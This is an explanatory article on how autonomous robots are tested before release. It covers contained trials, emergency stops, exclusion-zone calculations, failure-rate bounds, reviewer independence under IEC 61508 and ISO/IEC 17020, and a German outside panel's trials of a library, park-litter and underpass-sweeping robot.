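# Testing autonomous robots before release: contained trials, independent reviewers and unexpected behaviour

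## What a contained robot trial is and what makes its judges independent

A contained trial tests an autonomous robot, a machine that chooses its own movements from sensor readings, in a closed area that only the people needed for the test may enter. Developers hold these trials before they let a robot work among customers, patients or passers-by. Some runs check that the robot does its job. In others, testers look for failures by blocking its path, corrupting its sensor readings, or leaving it running for hours. If the robot then lurches, falls or drives off, nobody is close enough to get hurt.

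Somebody then has to decide whether the robot is ready. The developers know it best, but they have spent years on it and usually want to sell it. Companies therefore sometimes call in an independent reviewer, a person or body that neither built the robot nor gains from the verdict. For some products, the law requires them to do so. Reviewers differ a good deal in how independent they really are.

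Testing practice is less settled in robotics than in ordinary software. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) maps 247 papers on robot testing against the established theory of software testing, and describes the field as fragmented and often ad hoc. It counts 43 papers that deal mainly with testing in simulation and only 13 that deal mainly with testing in the real world. Less has therefore been published about physical trials, though what companies do in their own testing may differ from what researchers publish.

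### Unexpected behaviour, faults and failed tasks

Unexpected behaviour is anything a robot does that its developers neither intended nor predicted for the conditions it was in, whether or not it causes harm. A fault is a defect in the machine or its program, such as wrong or missing code. A failure is the inability to perform a required function within stated limits, a definition Chur and colleagues take from software testing.

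They use the example of an imagined restaurant robot, a wheeled machine with one arm that takes orders, carries food and clears tables. It must recognise customers' hand gestures, never crash into people and never exceed 0.8 m/s. If chairs block the aisle and the robot waits and calls a waiter, it has failed its task in a way its designers planned for. If a worn wheel sensor makes it misjudge its position, and worn sensors were on the developers' list of things to check, that is an ordinary fault. Now suppose a customer stretches, and the robot classifies the raised arm as a summons and sets off across the room with another customer's food. Every part works, the robot stays under 0.8 m/s and it touches no one, but nobody predicted this behaviour, so a trial team should record it.

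A robot can fail at a task safely or cause damage while completing it. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a household robot must keep protecting people, animals and property even when it cannot do what its owner asked, and that this protection can fail even when every component works as designed. In their example, a user asks the robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm follows a collision-free path, but the cord tightens and tips the pitcher over without the robot ever touching it.

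The lamp is a thought experiment, but Tsai and colleagues also cite physical tests of CORE, a system that infers safety rules for a moving robot from camera images. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misjudging the situation or placing the safe boundary wrongly, not from enforcing a correct boundary. This fits the argument's prediction, though 30 trials on one robot is a small sample.

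A trial needs two separate verdicts, one on whether the robot finished its task and one on whether it stayed safe. It also needs a note of anything surprising, even when both verdicts are good.

### Why tests for known faults miss unknown ones

Chur and colleagues divide a test case into four parts: the state of the robot and its surroundings beforehand, the input, the expected outcome, and the state afterwards. The expected outcome causes difficulty because a tester can write one only for a situation they have already thought of. Even if a run happens to produce an unforeseen situation, the tester checks only the outcomes written down beforehand. If those cover only speed and contact with people, a robot that meets both requirements and then parks across a fire exit passes. Microsoft's safety rules for robots on its own premises do tell staff to make sure that mobile robots never block emergency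 exits, but somebody had to think of that hazard before writing the rule.

Foretellix, a company that builds verification tools, separates expected bugs in driverless cars from unexpected ones in *What's new in AV verification* (2017), its report on a symposium in Stuttgart. Testers know which range of conditions to search for an expected bug, but not for an unexpected one. They can search that range closely, for instance by having another car cut in at every gap from a centimetre to two metres. Tests for expected bugs also catch some unexpected ones, but inefficiently. The consultant Brad Templeton, writing about the same symposium in Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017), applies this to regulation, arguing that tests designed for certification are good at showing that a car lacks the bugs people have seen before, but poor at finding new ones.

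Sometimes the requirements are wrong. Yoav Hollander (2025), also of Foretellix, uses the term "spec bug" for a case where the stated requirements fail to capture what people want, and suggests that such bugs may be the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. He cites no accident count to support this judgement, and his firm sells a remedy. Still, his reasoning is hard to fault. Tests that developers derive from the specification won't reveal a spec bug, because they repeat the same mistake.

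Testers have a few partial solutions to this problem. They can vary conditions at random, run the robot for a long time, or hand it to outsiders who do not share the developers' assumptions. Tsai and colleagues propose paired runs in which the request, the lamp and the pitcher stay the same and only the cord's ability to pull the pitcher changes. A robot that moves the same way in both runs has not taken the cord's effect into account. Simon Burton, of the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, describes rebuilding a surprising event from the field in simulation and generating many variations of it until the system's limits show. This helps testers understand the fault behind that event, but other unknown faults may remain.

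### From hazard analysis to a public run

A cautious trial proceeds in stages, each exposing the robot to a little more of the world than the last. Developers do not all use the same stages, but the ones below are ordered by how dangerous they are.

A contained trial starts with a written hazard analysis, in which the team lists what the robot could do to a person, how likely that is, and what would prevent it. Microsoft asks for such an analysis for every new robot and every new task, and its occupational-safety office must approve the form before work starts. Before the team runs even a simulation, each hazard should have a safeguard, and someone outside the project should have read the list. It also helps to write down at this point what result would end the trial, because a team that decides after seeing the result will be tempted to explain it away.

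Simulation comes next because it is cheap and repeatable, and a team can run thousands of variations overnight without breaking anything. But Chur and colleagues point out that simulators imperfectly reproduce friction, the bending of materials and sensor noise, and a robot may depend on exactly those. The team can move on once the software handles every listed hazard that the simulator can represent and the team has marked the rest, which it must look for in the first physical runs.

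Next, the real robot moves under restraint. A wheeled robot stands on blocks with its wheels off the floor, a legged one hangs from a frame, and an arm runs at a fraction of its speed and force. Microsoft wants any new robot to have a start-up plan that includes mechanical, electrical and operational tests, both with and without power. A hanging robot is subject to forces that it would never meet on the ground, so good behaviour on the frame is weak evidence of how it will behave on the floor. This stage can establish that the stop button works. Before removing the restraint, the team should press the button in every mode of operation and measure how long the robot takes to come to rest.

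In the contained trial proper, the robot runs at full speed in a closed area with nobody near it. Testers try to provoke unexpected behaviour, and long, dull runs are worth doing. Before the robot leaves the closed area, the team should be able to explain each unexpected behaviour or show that a safeguard would contain it if it happened again. The team should also have enough clean runs, all on the software version it plans to release, to support the failure rate it claims. The reviewer should have seen the full record, including the bad runs.

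In the last stage, the robot operates among people who have not agreed to take part in a test, with a supervisor nearby. Microsoft requires a robot user to escort any mobile service robot that has no defined route, or to keep it in direct line of sight while it operates. The first public runs should be slower and simpler than the closed ones, so that bystanders are the only new factor.

Teams also have to return to earlier stages of testing after some changes. Mary Ann Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains how engineers handle changes to the safety systems of industrial plants. Even a new threshold value or a replacement sensor with a different range can require them to go back to the hazard analysis. If developers applied that rule strictly to a robot whose software they update every week, the robot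 would spend much of its time in the early stages of testing.

### Stopping the robot and keeping people away

The exclusion zone is the area around a robot under test that nobody may enter while the robot can move. This includes times when the robot is standing still with its motors live, because it may start again. Microsoft's staff must stay outside what the company calls the risk zone until the machine is in emergency stop or has no power. Under the company's rules for physical barriers, nobody should be able to defeat a barrier without tools, opening one during a hazard should shut the robot down, closing it again must not restart the robot, and a person shut inside must be able to get out even in a power cut.

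A tether limits how far the robot can travel or fall, and can be used alongside a fence or where a fence is impractical. It works without electronics. The team must anchor it firmly enough to withstand the robot's strongest pull, and must make the zone large enough to allow for the tether's full length.

An emergency stop is a control, separate from the robot's ordinary software, that a person uses to halt the robot at once. Microsoft requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Separation matters because the software itself may have failed. If the button only sends the control program a request to stop, a frozen program won't respond. A radio-controlled stop should also halt the robot when the signal is lost, as well as when someone presses the button.

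Engineers sort stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts power at once, and the robot coasts, drops or locks its brakes.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled halt first and then cuts power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Category 0 depends least on the electronics, so it suits a wheeled robot on level ground. It suits an arm holding a heavy part only if the arm has brakes that close when power is lost, and it can make a standing humanoid fall, because the humanoid needs working motors to stay upright. Category 2 keeps the robot balanced but also leaves it able to move, which is undesirable when it has just behaved unexpectedly. Tsai and colleagues add that stopping may itself be hazardous, because a robot that abandons a task while holding a full container still has to put the container down. The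 hazard analysis therefore has to specify a stop for each state the robot can be in, and one button may not work for all of them.

One named person should have the power to end the test without asking anybody, and should have no other job while the robot runs. The operator is a bad choice because they are busy with the task and want it to succeed. Microsoft suggests a spotter beside the operator when the work calls for one. Before the robot is switched on, everyone in the area should know who can end the test.

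Logging makes the trial useful afterwards. A good log records the sensor readings, motor commands, software version, every press of a stop button and a video, all timed by the same clock, and it survives a power cut. Without it, nobody can tell whether the robot misjudged the scene or judged it correctly but moved badly, and these faults need different repairs.

The log also has to record every intervention, meaning any moment when a person or an outside device stops or corrects the robot. Each intervention counts as a rescue, not a success, even if the robot then finishes the job. If an operator catches a robot in three of 30 runs and the other 27 succeed, the failure rate is 10%, though a team that scored the catches as successes would report a perfect record. It also counts as a rescue when a tether takes the robot's weight or the robot runs into a fence.

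Operators object to this rule with some reason, because a nervous operator will stop a robot that was about to correct itself, and the count then makes the robot look worse than it is. But nobody knows what would have happened without the intervention, and the operator judged at the time that waiting was too risky. A team can replay the log in simulation and publish its estimate of how many rescues were unnecessary, but it should publish the raw count too.

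### How large the exclusion zone must be

The least the zone can be is the distance that the robot covers between the moment something goes wrong and the moment it stands still. If the robot moves at speed v, the person at the button takes time t to react, and the robot brakes at a steady rate a, that distance is

v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the robot travels at full speed before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 1.5 m/s, about walking pace, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 2 m/s², the robot travels 1.5 m and then 0.56 m, about 2.1 m in all. If it is 1.8 m tall and may topple at the end, its head can land another 1.8 m away, so the zone has to extend about 3.9 m from the robot in every direction it might travel.

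Each input is an assumption about a machine that has, by hypothesis, just done something unforeseen. It is worth seeing what happens when they fail one at a time:

| Case | Speed | Reaction | Braking | Stopping distance | With a 1.8 m fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1.5 m/s | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 2.1 m | 3.9 m |
| Operator looks away | 1.5 m/s | 2 s | 2 m/s² | 3.6 m | 5.4 m |
| Robot coasts to a halt | 1.5 m/s | 1 s | 0.5 m/s² | 3.8 m | 5.6 m |
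| Speed limit fails | 3 m/s | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 5.3 m | 7.1 m |

Speed matters most because it is squared in the second term. A speed limit set only in the control software does not protect against a fault in that software, so the cautious value for v is the fastest the motors can physically drive the machine. The calculation should use the deceleration of the stop that the team will actually trigger, because a controlled halt may slow the robot at 2 m/s², while a robot that loses power rolls on.

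The formula also assumes that people stand still. In the planned case the robot takes 1.75 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.8 m in that time. The team therefore either extends the zone to about 6.7 m or puts up a fence, which is usually cheaper than the extra floor space.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a robot completes 30 trials without a failure. Its failure rate might be zero. It might also be 5%, with a lucky month.

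If each trial has a true chance of failure p, and the trials do not influence one another, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the largest failure rate that the results leave plausible. The bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30 trials without a failure, the bound is 9.5%, so a robot that fails about one time in ten would still pass all 30 about one time in twenty.

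The bound shrinks slowly as clean trials accumulate. It falls to 1% after 300 of them, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of testing. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 4,700 trials. The scoring rule therefore matters a great deal, because counting the three rescues in the example above as failures raises the bound after 30 trials from 9.5% to about 24%.

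All of this assumes that the trials resemble the use the claim covers. Thirty runs along the same corridor on the same afternoon are closer to one repeated trial than to thirty separate trials. A series on dry concrete bounds the failure rate on dry concrete but is little help in estimating the rate on wet tiles. When testers deliberately choose the hardest situations, the failure rate in the trial can be far above the rate in service, and the trial is then more useful for identifying repairs than for estimating the rate in service.

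New software weakens the inference further, because the old trials tested a different version of the robot and a repair for one problem may create another. Strictly, the count of clean runs goes back to zero unless the team can show that the change could not have affected the robot's behaviour. That is very hard to show after retraining a learned policy (a control program that developers train from data). Resetting the count also makes it possible to hide failures. Suppose a robot fails one run in ten, and the team starts a new series after every failure, making changes that have no effect. Each series of 30 runs has about a 4% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean series in ten attempts is about 35%. If the team reports only that series, a reader has no way to know about the others, so the reviewer needs to see the abandoned series too.

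### Grades of independence

Two families of standards grade reviewers' independence, and neither was written specifically for robots. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions, meaning the parts of a machine that people rely on to prevent injury, such as the circuit that halts the machine when someone opens its gate. It assigns each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 for those that must be most reliable. It also calls for a functional safety assessment, an independent review of whether the developers followed the standard and whether the result meets the claimed level.

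Higher levels require a more independent reviewer. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's summary of the 2010 edition, gives the minimum for each level. Level 1 requires an independent person, who can be a colleague who did not work on the design. One independent person is still enough at level 2, though a separate department is preferable. Level 3 requires at least a separate department and preferably a separate organisation, and level 4 requires a separate organisation. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains the scale as a guard against both technical error and self-confirmation bias, the habit of finding what one hoped to find. Intertek is a certification firm that sells outside assessments, so it has reason to stress this, but the scale itself comes from the standard.

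Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces guidance on the standard, says that a company may use its own staff as the "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A large robot maker could therefore meet the strictest grade without involving anyone from outside the company.

The assessment is also light. Lundteigen describes one or two people who prepare for a few days, then spend one or two days on interviews and spot checks of the main documents. Industrial plants must have one such assessment before start-up. She also reads the 2010 edition as ruling out artificial intelligence in safety functions, because training data give only a vague specification and nobody can review a trained system line by line. If a robot runs on a learned policy, an assessor working to this standard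 can vouch for the emergency stop and the speed limiter, but not for the policy.

That edition remains in force. The third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Its draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds a binding annex that sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation as well as for audit and assessment. The committee could still change the draft.

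The other standard, ISO/IEC 17020, governs inspection bodies, the organisations that examine a product or installation and decide whether it meets requirements. Older accounts list three types of body, A, B and C. ISO (2026) published a third edition in March that reduces these to Type A and Type non-A. Bodies accredited under the 2012 edition have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, so the old types will remain in use for a while.

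NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation authority, sets out the strict rules for Type A bodies. A Type A body may not take part in designing, making, selling, owning, using or maintaining the item it inspects, or any competing item. It also may not share owners, board members or senior managers with a company that does, unless those people cannot influence the result. Contracts that would give such a company control over the inspection body also count as a link. A Type non-A body may belong to the manufacturer, but it must keep inspection separate from its other work. The same person may not design and inspect the same item unless the rules of a particular inspection scheme allow it.

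Both types must be impartial. *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from CITA, the international association of vehicle inspectors, describes this as a key structural change in the new edition, which requires impartiality from all inspection bodies but allows different levels of independence. Impartiality is about how inspectors judge, while independence is about who could pressure them, which an outsider can check in an ownership register.

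### Pay, test design, data and knowledge

An organisation chart only partly shows whether a reviewer is independent. A reviewer who works for another company can still depend on the developer in ways that the grades of independence barely cover.

Pay is an obvious threat to a reviewer's independence. ISO/IEC 17020 forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences results, which rules out a bonus for every pass. But the robot's maker can still be the inspection body's client, and a body that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to please the maker, however it pays its inspectors. It helps if the fee is due whatever the verdict and if a regulator or buyer chooses the reviewer.

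Test design gets less attention and may matter more. Even an honest reviewer who runs the developer's own list of tests will miss whatever the developer forgot to test. Templeton argued that once a new test scenario for driverless cars exposes a weakness, every manufacturer fixes that weakness and the scenario loses its value, so an outside tester needs new scenarios each time. He also expected manufacturers to pay more for dangerous new scenarios than government agencies would, which would leave the official judge with old ones.

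Reviewers need the raw logs to recount the rescues and look for abandoned test series, because a summary lets them check little more than the arithmetic. But ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection bodies to keep what they learn confidential, except for what the client has published or agreed to release and what the law requires them to disclose. An inspector who finds something alarming and reports it to the client may therefore have no right to tell anyone else.

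The last way to make judges independent is to limit what they know. In a blind test, the judge does not know which system is being tested, so loyalty, reputation and price cannot affect the score. Laboratories that compare learned policies can do this by not telling the scorer which policy controls the robot. Blinding works well for questions with a countable answer, such as whether the robot put the cup on the shelf, but badly for a safety review, because a reviewer looking for unexpected behaviour wants to know how the machine works and where its makers took shortcuts. A trial that needs both can have some people score blind and others read the design files.

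## Three service robots tested by an outside panel in Germany, 2023–2025

Between 2023 and 2025 a panel of researchers and safety specialists in Germany judged three service robots, meaning robots that do useful tasks for people at home, at work or in public. One recommended books in a library, one picked up litter in a park, and one swept a pedestrian underpass at a railway station. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how the panel chose its tests and what happened at each site. The aim was to work out how to judge robots that are partway between the laboratory and everyday use, rather than to rank the three. All three are on sale in Germany, but the projects used them in roles that were still experimental.

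### Three robots and three phases

The library robot was Pepper, a white humanoid 120 cm tall that weighs 28 kg. It talked with visitors through a large language model, a program trained on text to generate replies, and it stayed attached to its charging station throughout. Angsa Robotics makes the park robot, which is about waist-high and sucks up cigarette butts and bottle caps. Its target speed in autonomous mode is 0.3 m/s, about a fifth of walking pace. The underpass robot, an Adlatus SR1300, sweeps in parallel lanes and turns on the spot at the end of each, which can leave pedestrians only 60 cm between the robot and the wall.

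In Phase 1 the deployers, the project teams that put each robot to work, proposed criteria in four categories: how well the robot did its task, how well it dealt with people, how safe it was, and whether it was economically viable. The panel discussed and settled the criteria at a workshop in Bonn in December 2023. Each robot was tested for one day in a closed or cordoned area in Phase 2 and for one day in a public place in Phase 3.

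| Robot | Phase 2: closed or cordoned area | Phase 3: public place |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper (library) | Laboratory room in Bottrop, November 2024 | City library in Duisburg, June 2025 |
| Angsa (park litter) | 56 m² with synthetic lawn on concrete in Stuttgart, November 2024 | Lawn and gravel outside a museum in Munich, May 2025 |
| Adlatus (underpass) | 67.6 m² of the underpass at Ulm main station, November 2024 | 129.5 m² of an underpass at the same station, June 2025 |

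Phase 2 was contained in that the public stayed out, but some people still stood close to the moving robots. In Ulm, invited participants met the sweeper inside the cordon while the panel watched from a distance to see when an encounter became uncomfortable. In Stuttgart, panel members interacted with the litter robot themselves. Some exposure was unavoidable, because nobody can judge how an encounter feels without being near the robot. The safest order would be to finish the collision and stop tests before letting anyone near, but Memmesheimer and colleagues do not say whether the panel did so.

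Even Phase 3 was partly contained. Pedestrians still used the underpass, but many kept away from the robot, partly because the area around its workspace was marked.

The programme aimed for technology readiness levels 6 and 7 on a nine-step scale from basic principle to proven product. Rönnau, Behnke and Becker (2023), in *Roboter für Assistenzfunktionen*, describe level 6 as a short demonstration in a realistic environment and level 7 as a prototype operating long-term in the real world. A single day in a park fits level 6 better than level 7. Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge that long-term tests were out of scope.

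### Who sat on the panel

The panel consisted of fifteen roboticists, psychologists, business economists and safety experts from seven institutions, with four to seven of them present at each event. Only one person attended every event, and that person briefed the others beforehand so that they would apply the criteria consistently. When members could not come, their institutions sent colleagues from the same discipline, so a robot's Phase 2 and Phase 3 scores may come partly from different people.

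The safety judges came from occupational safety and product certification. Two of the institutions behind the study, IFA (the occupational-safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance) and TÜV SÜD (a testing and certification company), work in these fields. But the leads of the three robot projects also sat on the panel, and Memmesheimer and colleagues do not say whether the leads stepped aside when their own robots were judged.

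The other experts also had ties to the projects. Germany's research ministry picked three projects from fifteen proposals, as Rönnau and colleagues explain, and set up a transfer centre, RimA, to support them. The panel drew experts from this centre, and TÜV SÜD is one of its four members. According to the University of Bonn's *BMBF funds “Robots in Everyday Life” transfer center* (2021), RimA's main goal is to help the projects and other institutions bring robots into everyday life.

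IFA had an even closer connection to the litter robot. IFA's *The "rokit" robot competence and interaction test cluster* and Fraunhofer IFF's *rokit Competence Center for the Use of Service Robots in Public Spaces* both list IFA and the robot's maker, Angsa Robotics, as partners in rokit, the project behind the park trials. IFA also developed safety metrics within rokit and applied them in benchmarking trials, so it had an interest in showing that its method worked.

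IFA and Angsa are entirely separate organisations, as the strictest grade of independence in IEC 61508 requires. But they shared a project and a public funder, and both would benefit if the project went well. The panel was therefore less independent than the phrase "outside panel" suggests, though more independent than a company's own test team. None of this proves that anybody softened a verdict, and the panel did publish failures of the Angsa robot.

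### Missing safety standards for public places

Memmesheimer and colleagues found no safety standard in Germany for everyday encounters between robots and the public, so the panel had no ready-made standard to apply. Most existing standards come from industry and assume that anyone near the machine is a healthy adult of working age who has been briefed on its risks. A five-year-old in a park has had no such briefing and may not be able to get out of the way.

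Robots in public places can also cause harm indirectly. A litter robot could pick up somebody's medical supplies, or knock over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers.

ISO's main standard for industrial robots, in its 2025 edition, excludes places open to the public or to people of all ages. The nearest alternative is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Its planned replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in both personal and commercial use, but in June 2026 it was still a final draft awaiting approval. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), sets no requirements for service robots that take part in road traffic. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, still at the earlier working-draft stage, contains rules common to industrial and service robots and recognises that people of any age or ability may use service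 robots.

Manufacturers must meet the general safety goals in European machinery law, but the law leaves technical detail to voluntary standards. Rönnau and colleagues report that the lack of standards for particular products unsettles many makers of service robots, who want specific requirements to design to. IFA also finds that existing requirements are often insufficient for public spaces. Fraunhofer IFF cites the lack of legal and ethical frameworks and established good practice as a major reason why robots in public had remained prototypes or stayed in marked-off areas.

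For Pepper, the panel therefore agreed to use the personal-care standard and a specification for collaborative industrial robots. For the sweeper, it agreed to use a standard for commercial floor-cleaning machines. It made its own test objects for the park.

### Test pieces in place of people

Testers cannot responsibly put a child in front of a robot to see whether it will stop, so they use a test piece, a standard object that stands in for a person or a hazard. Industrial test pieces are mostly cylinders and cones that represent an adult's body or legs. Their surface matters as much as their shape, because a laser scanner detects an object by the light the object reflects. One standard for such scanners requires a black surface that reflects only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers, as well as a white surface and a highly reflective one.

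For the park, the panel wanted objects that represented what the robot would meet there, that other testers could reproduce, and that were quick to set up. It settled on four:

- A standing five-year-old is a cylinder 53 cm high and 12 cm across, on top of a 47 cm section that narrows to 4.5 cm at the ground.
- A squatting five-year-old is a cylinder 50 cm high and 30 cm across.
- A hiking pole is a pipe 125 cm long and 2 cm thick.
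- The leg of a charcoal grill is a chrome pipe 55 cm long and 1.1 cm thick.

The first three were covered in denim or molleton, a cloth that reflects little light. The hiking pole was included because a robot that does not react to it may cause the person using the pole to fall.

In Stuttgart, the robot's camera detected the objects in "most instances" but missed the grill leg. The panel had deliberately chosen this chrome pipe because it is thin and shiny enough to be difficult even for a safety laser scanner to detect. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not report how many times the panel presented each object, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate or tell whether the camera ever missed the child.

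The robot detected people with a bumper and a camera, but only the bumper was part of a safety function. The panel tested the camera as if it were too, to see what makes public places difficult. Even a perfect result would not have justified relying on the camera for safety, because a safety function also needs evidence of how rarely its electronics and software fail.

The test pieces stood still, but a child may run into the robot's path from the side, and then the robot's reaction time matters as well as its ability to detect the child. The panel made the child-sized pieces for the park. None appear in the published results for the underpass, although children use railway stations too. The sweeper there had to detect a black cylinder from the floor-cleaning standard, along with other objects.

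### Collision, stop and stair tests

The bumper reacts only when the robot touches something, so the panel needed to know how hard the robot hits. The panel drove the robot into four measuring devices at a target speed of 0.3 m/s. These devices imitate the give of human tissue and record the force over time. Inspectors use the same kind of equipment on automatic doors and on industrial robots that work beside people.

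The devices had different stiffnesses because some parts of the body give more than others. A simple model shows how stiffness and speed affect the force. Suppose a robot of mass m moves at speed v and hits a body part that behaves like a spring of stiffness k, with its motors already off. The robot stops when all its energy of motion, ½mv², has gone into the spring, and the peak force is then

F = v·√(k·m)

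A stiff shin receives a higher peak force than a soft thigh from the same robot. Doubling the speed doubles the peak force. If the motors keep pushing until the bumper's signal stops them, the force is higher still.

The panel noticed that the robot moved faster under remote control than in autonomous mode, and that its impact force then exceeded the acceptable limit. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not give the speed or force under remote control. A developer could easily overlook this hazard because remote control seems safer with a person in charge, but an operator may well take over when the robot is stuck among people. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* has separate entries for autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes, so future testers may be less likely to test one mode and assume the results apply to the others.

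The panel also pressed the emergency stop on the litter robot and on the sweeper, and both stopped immediately. These were pass-or-fail tests, and the published results do not include stopping distances or the modes in which the panel pressed the button. Knowing the mode would matter most for the litter robot, which is faster in its remote mode.

The panel also tested the sweeper at the top of a staircase, since a heavy machine that drives off the edge could hit anyone below. The robot's laser scanner detected the edge, and the robot stopped in front of it. As with the other tests, this shows that the scanner worked that day, but the panel did not calculate how often the protective circuit would fail over years of use.

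Pepper was tested the least of the three robots. Everyone at the Bonn workshop had agreed to check the emergency stop on each robot, but Memmesheimer and colleagues report no such test for Pepper. They considered complex tests neither possible nor necessary, because the robot did not drive around and carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. But Pepper gestured with its arms, and people stood in front of it. Checking that the stop button also halted the arms would have taken little effort.

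### Turns that made people step away

During Phase 2, the litter robot also occasionally made fast, sharp turns, and people had to get out of its turning circle quickly. None of the agreed safety tests covered this behaviour. The panel noticed it while filling in a questionnaire on interaction quality, which mainly covered whether the robot's purpose and state were clear and whether it was accessible to different people.

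This is the closest of the panel's findings to unexpected behaviour in the strict sense, because nobody had written a test for it. It also shows why observers with a broad brief are useful near the robot. A safety expert who ran only the listed stop, detection and collision tests could have passed the machine without recording a single turn.

Memmesheimer and colleagues do not mention the turns in their safety results, but turning is a safety issue too. The collision test measured the force at a forward speed of 0.3 m/s, but a robot that turns on the spot can swing its corners faster than it drives. If a corner is half a metre from the centre of the turn and the robot rotates 90 degrees in a second, the corner moves at almost 0.8 m/s, more than two and a half times the test speed. The study gives no turning rate, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that a result for driving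 straight ahead does not carry over to turning. The bumper may not help either if the robot hits a person with its side or rear.

### Why the log counted 219 items and the panel 23

In Munich, the panel hid a known quantity of litter in the grass and let the robot clean the lawn for 41 minutes. The project's internal report, which relied on the robot's own log, recorded 219 collected items for this run, while the panel counted 23.

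The two figures measure different things. The panel considered only the items it had placed in a designated area. The log covered everything the robot collected across the whole lawn, which was already full of cigarette butts. The log's total was also too high because the automatic classification counted rotten leaves and other similar-looking objects as butts.

| Munich, 41-minute run | Cigarette butts | Bottle caps | Total |
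|---|---|---|---|
| Placed by the panel | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| Placed and collected | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Placed and missed | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Collected according to the robot's log | 206 | 13 | 219 |

The panel's figure of 23 includes seven items that the robot missed, so the panel counted only 16 items collected, compared with 219 in the log. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe the gap as nearly tenfold, but it is almost fourteenfold when only collected items are counted.

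Both counts are valid, but they measure different things. The log gives a rough idea of the workload on a dirty lawn. It cannot show how well the robot finds litter, because it omits any item the robot did not detect. The panel knew what was on the ground, so it could work out that the robot had collected 16 of 23 items, or about 70%. An outside reviewer who received only the log would have had an impressively large count but no total to compare it with.

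The log included false positives, meaning objects that the robot wrongly treated as litter, but the panel's published tables give only hits and misses. In Phase 1 everyone had agreed to record all three. The rotten leaves, which were described in the internal report, are false positives. In a park where people put down keys, medicine and children's toys, a robot that collects the wrong things may do more harm than one that leaves a few cigarette butts behind. Ideally, a panel would scatter harmless decoys among the litter and count how many the robot collects.

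Most misses occurred because the robot steered around people and never reached the litter near them. Some bottle caps had sunk into the grass, where the suction could not lift them. On a gravel area with nobody in the way, the robot collected all 15 items in five and a half minutes. A developer could raise the score on the lawn by letting the robot pass closer to people, so the panel had to judge safety separately from the task. Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that no performance in another category should make up for a failure in safety.

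### How much weight the scores can bear

The deployers proposed the metrics for their own robots and chose where the Phase 2 test took place, which could be their own laboratory. This followed the "freestyle" stage of the European Robotics Challenges, a competition in which entrants set their own goals and had them reviewed by peers. One argument for this approach is that, with no standard to apply, the people who had studied the library or the park knew best what the robot had to do there, and the panel could demand changes. But tests that a team proposes for its own robot tend to miss problems the team has overlooked, and testing in a familiar room doesn't show whether the robot depends on conditions specific to that room. For safety, the experts set the scope first and the deployers made suggestions within it.

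Some tests were also scaled back after everyone had agreed on them. The original plan for the underpass was an area of 20 by 60 metres (1,200 m²), but the panel used 67.6 m² in Phase 2 and 129.5 m² in Phase 3, about a tenth of the planned area at most. It also left out broken glass in Phase 2. The working station may not have had more space available, but the robot had far fewer chances to go wrong in the smaller area.

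Pepper's scores are the weakest evidence in the study. Observers rated each checklist item from 0 to 5. The book recommendation counted for 60% of the total, the system's functions for 20%, and the greeting and farewell for 10% each. Pepper scored 35.7% in the laboratory and 43.18% in the library, which Memmesheimer and colleagues call a modest improvement. They acknowledge that each score comes from a single conversation.

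In the library conversation, a visitor was looking for a particular book. Pepper often misunderstood, got stuck processing for long periods, gave information about the book but not its location, and never said goodbye. If the missing farewell scored zero, a proper one would have added ten points, more than the difference between the two phases. One friendlier or shorter conversation could have reversed the result. The score does show that both conversations went badly, but the notes on what went wrong are more useful.

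Phase 3 was meant to collect the views of representative members of the public, but only panel members filled in the questionnaires at all three sites. The experts therefore had to guess how a stranger would feel about the robot. Passers-by kept their distance in Munich and Ulm, but they might have been either wary of the robot or simply on their way elsewhere.

Memmesheimer and colleagues accept most of these criticisms. They say the samples were inherently small because each event lasted a day, and that the judgements of interaction were mostly subjective. They also concede that they measured the robots against the panel's own criteria because no accepted standard existed. They regard this as a limitation of the whole field and intend their procedure to reduce it.

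### Why the safety tests stopped after Phase 2

The original plan included a safety check during the public trials, but the panel dropped it. Memmesheimer and colleagues give two different reasons. They write in their results that the panel agreed to finish after Phase 2 because nobody had changed the robots, and in their discussion that testing safety in real settings was out of scope.

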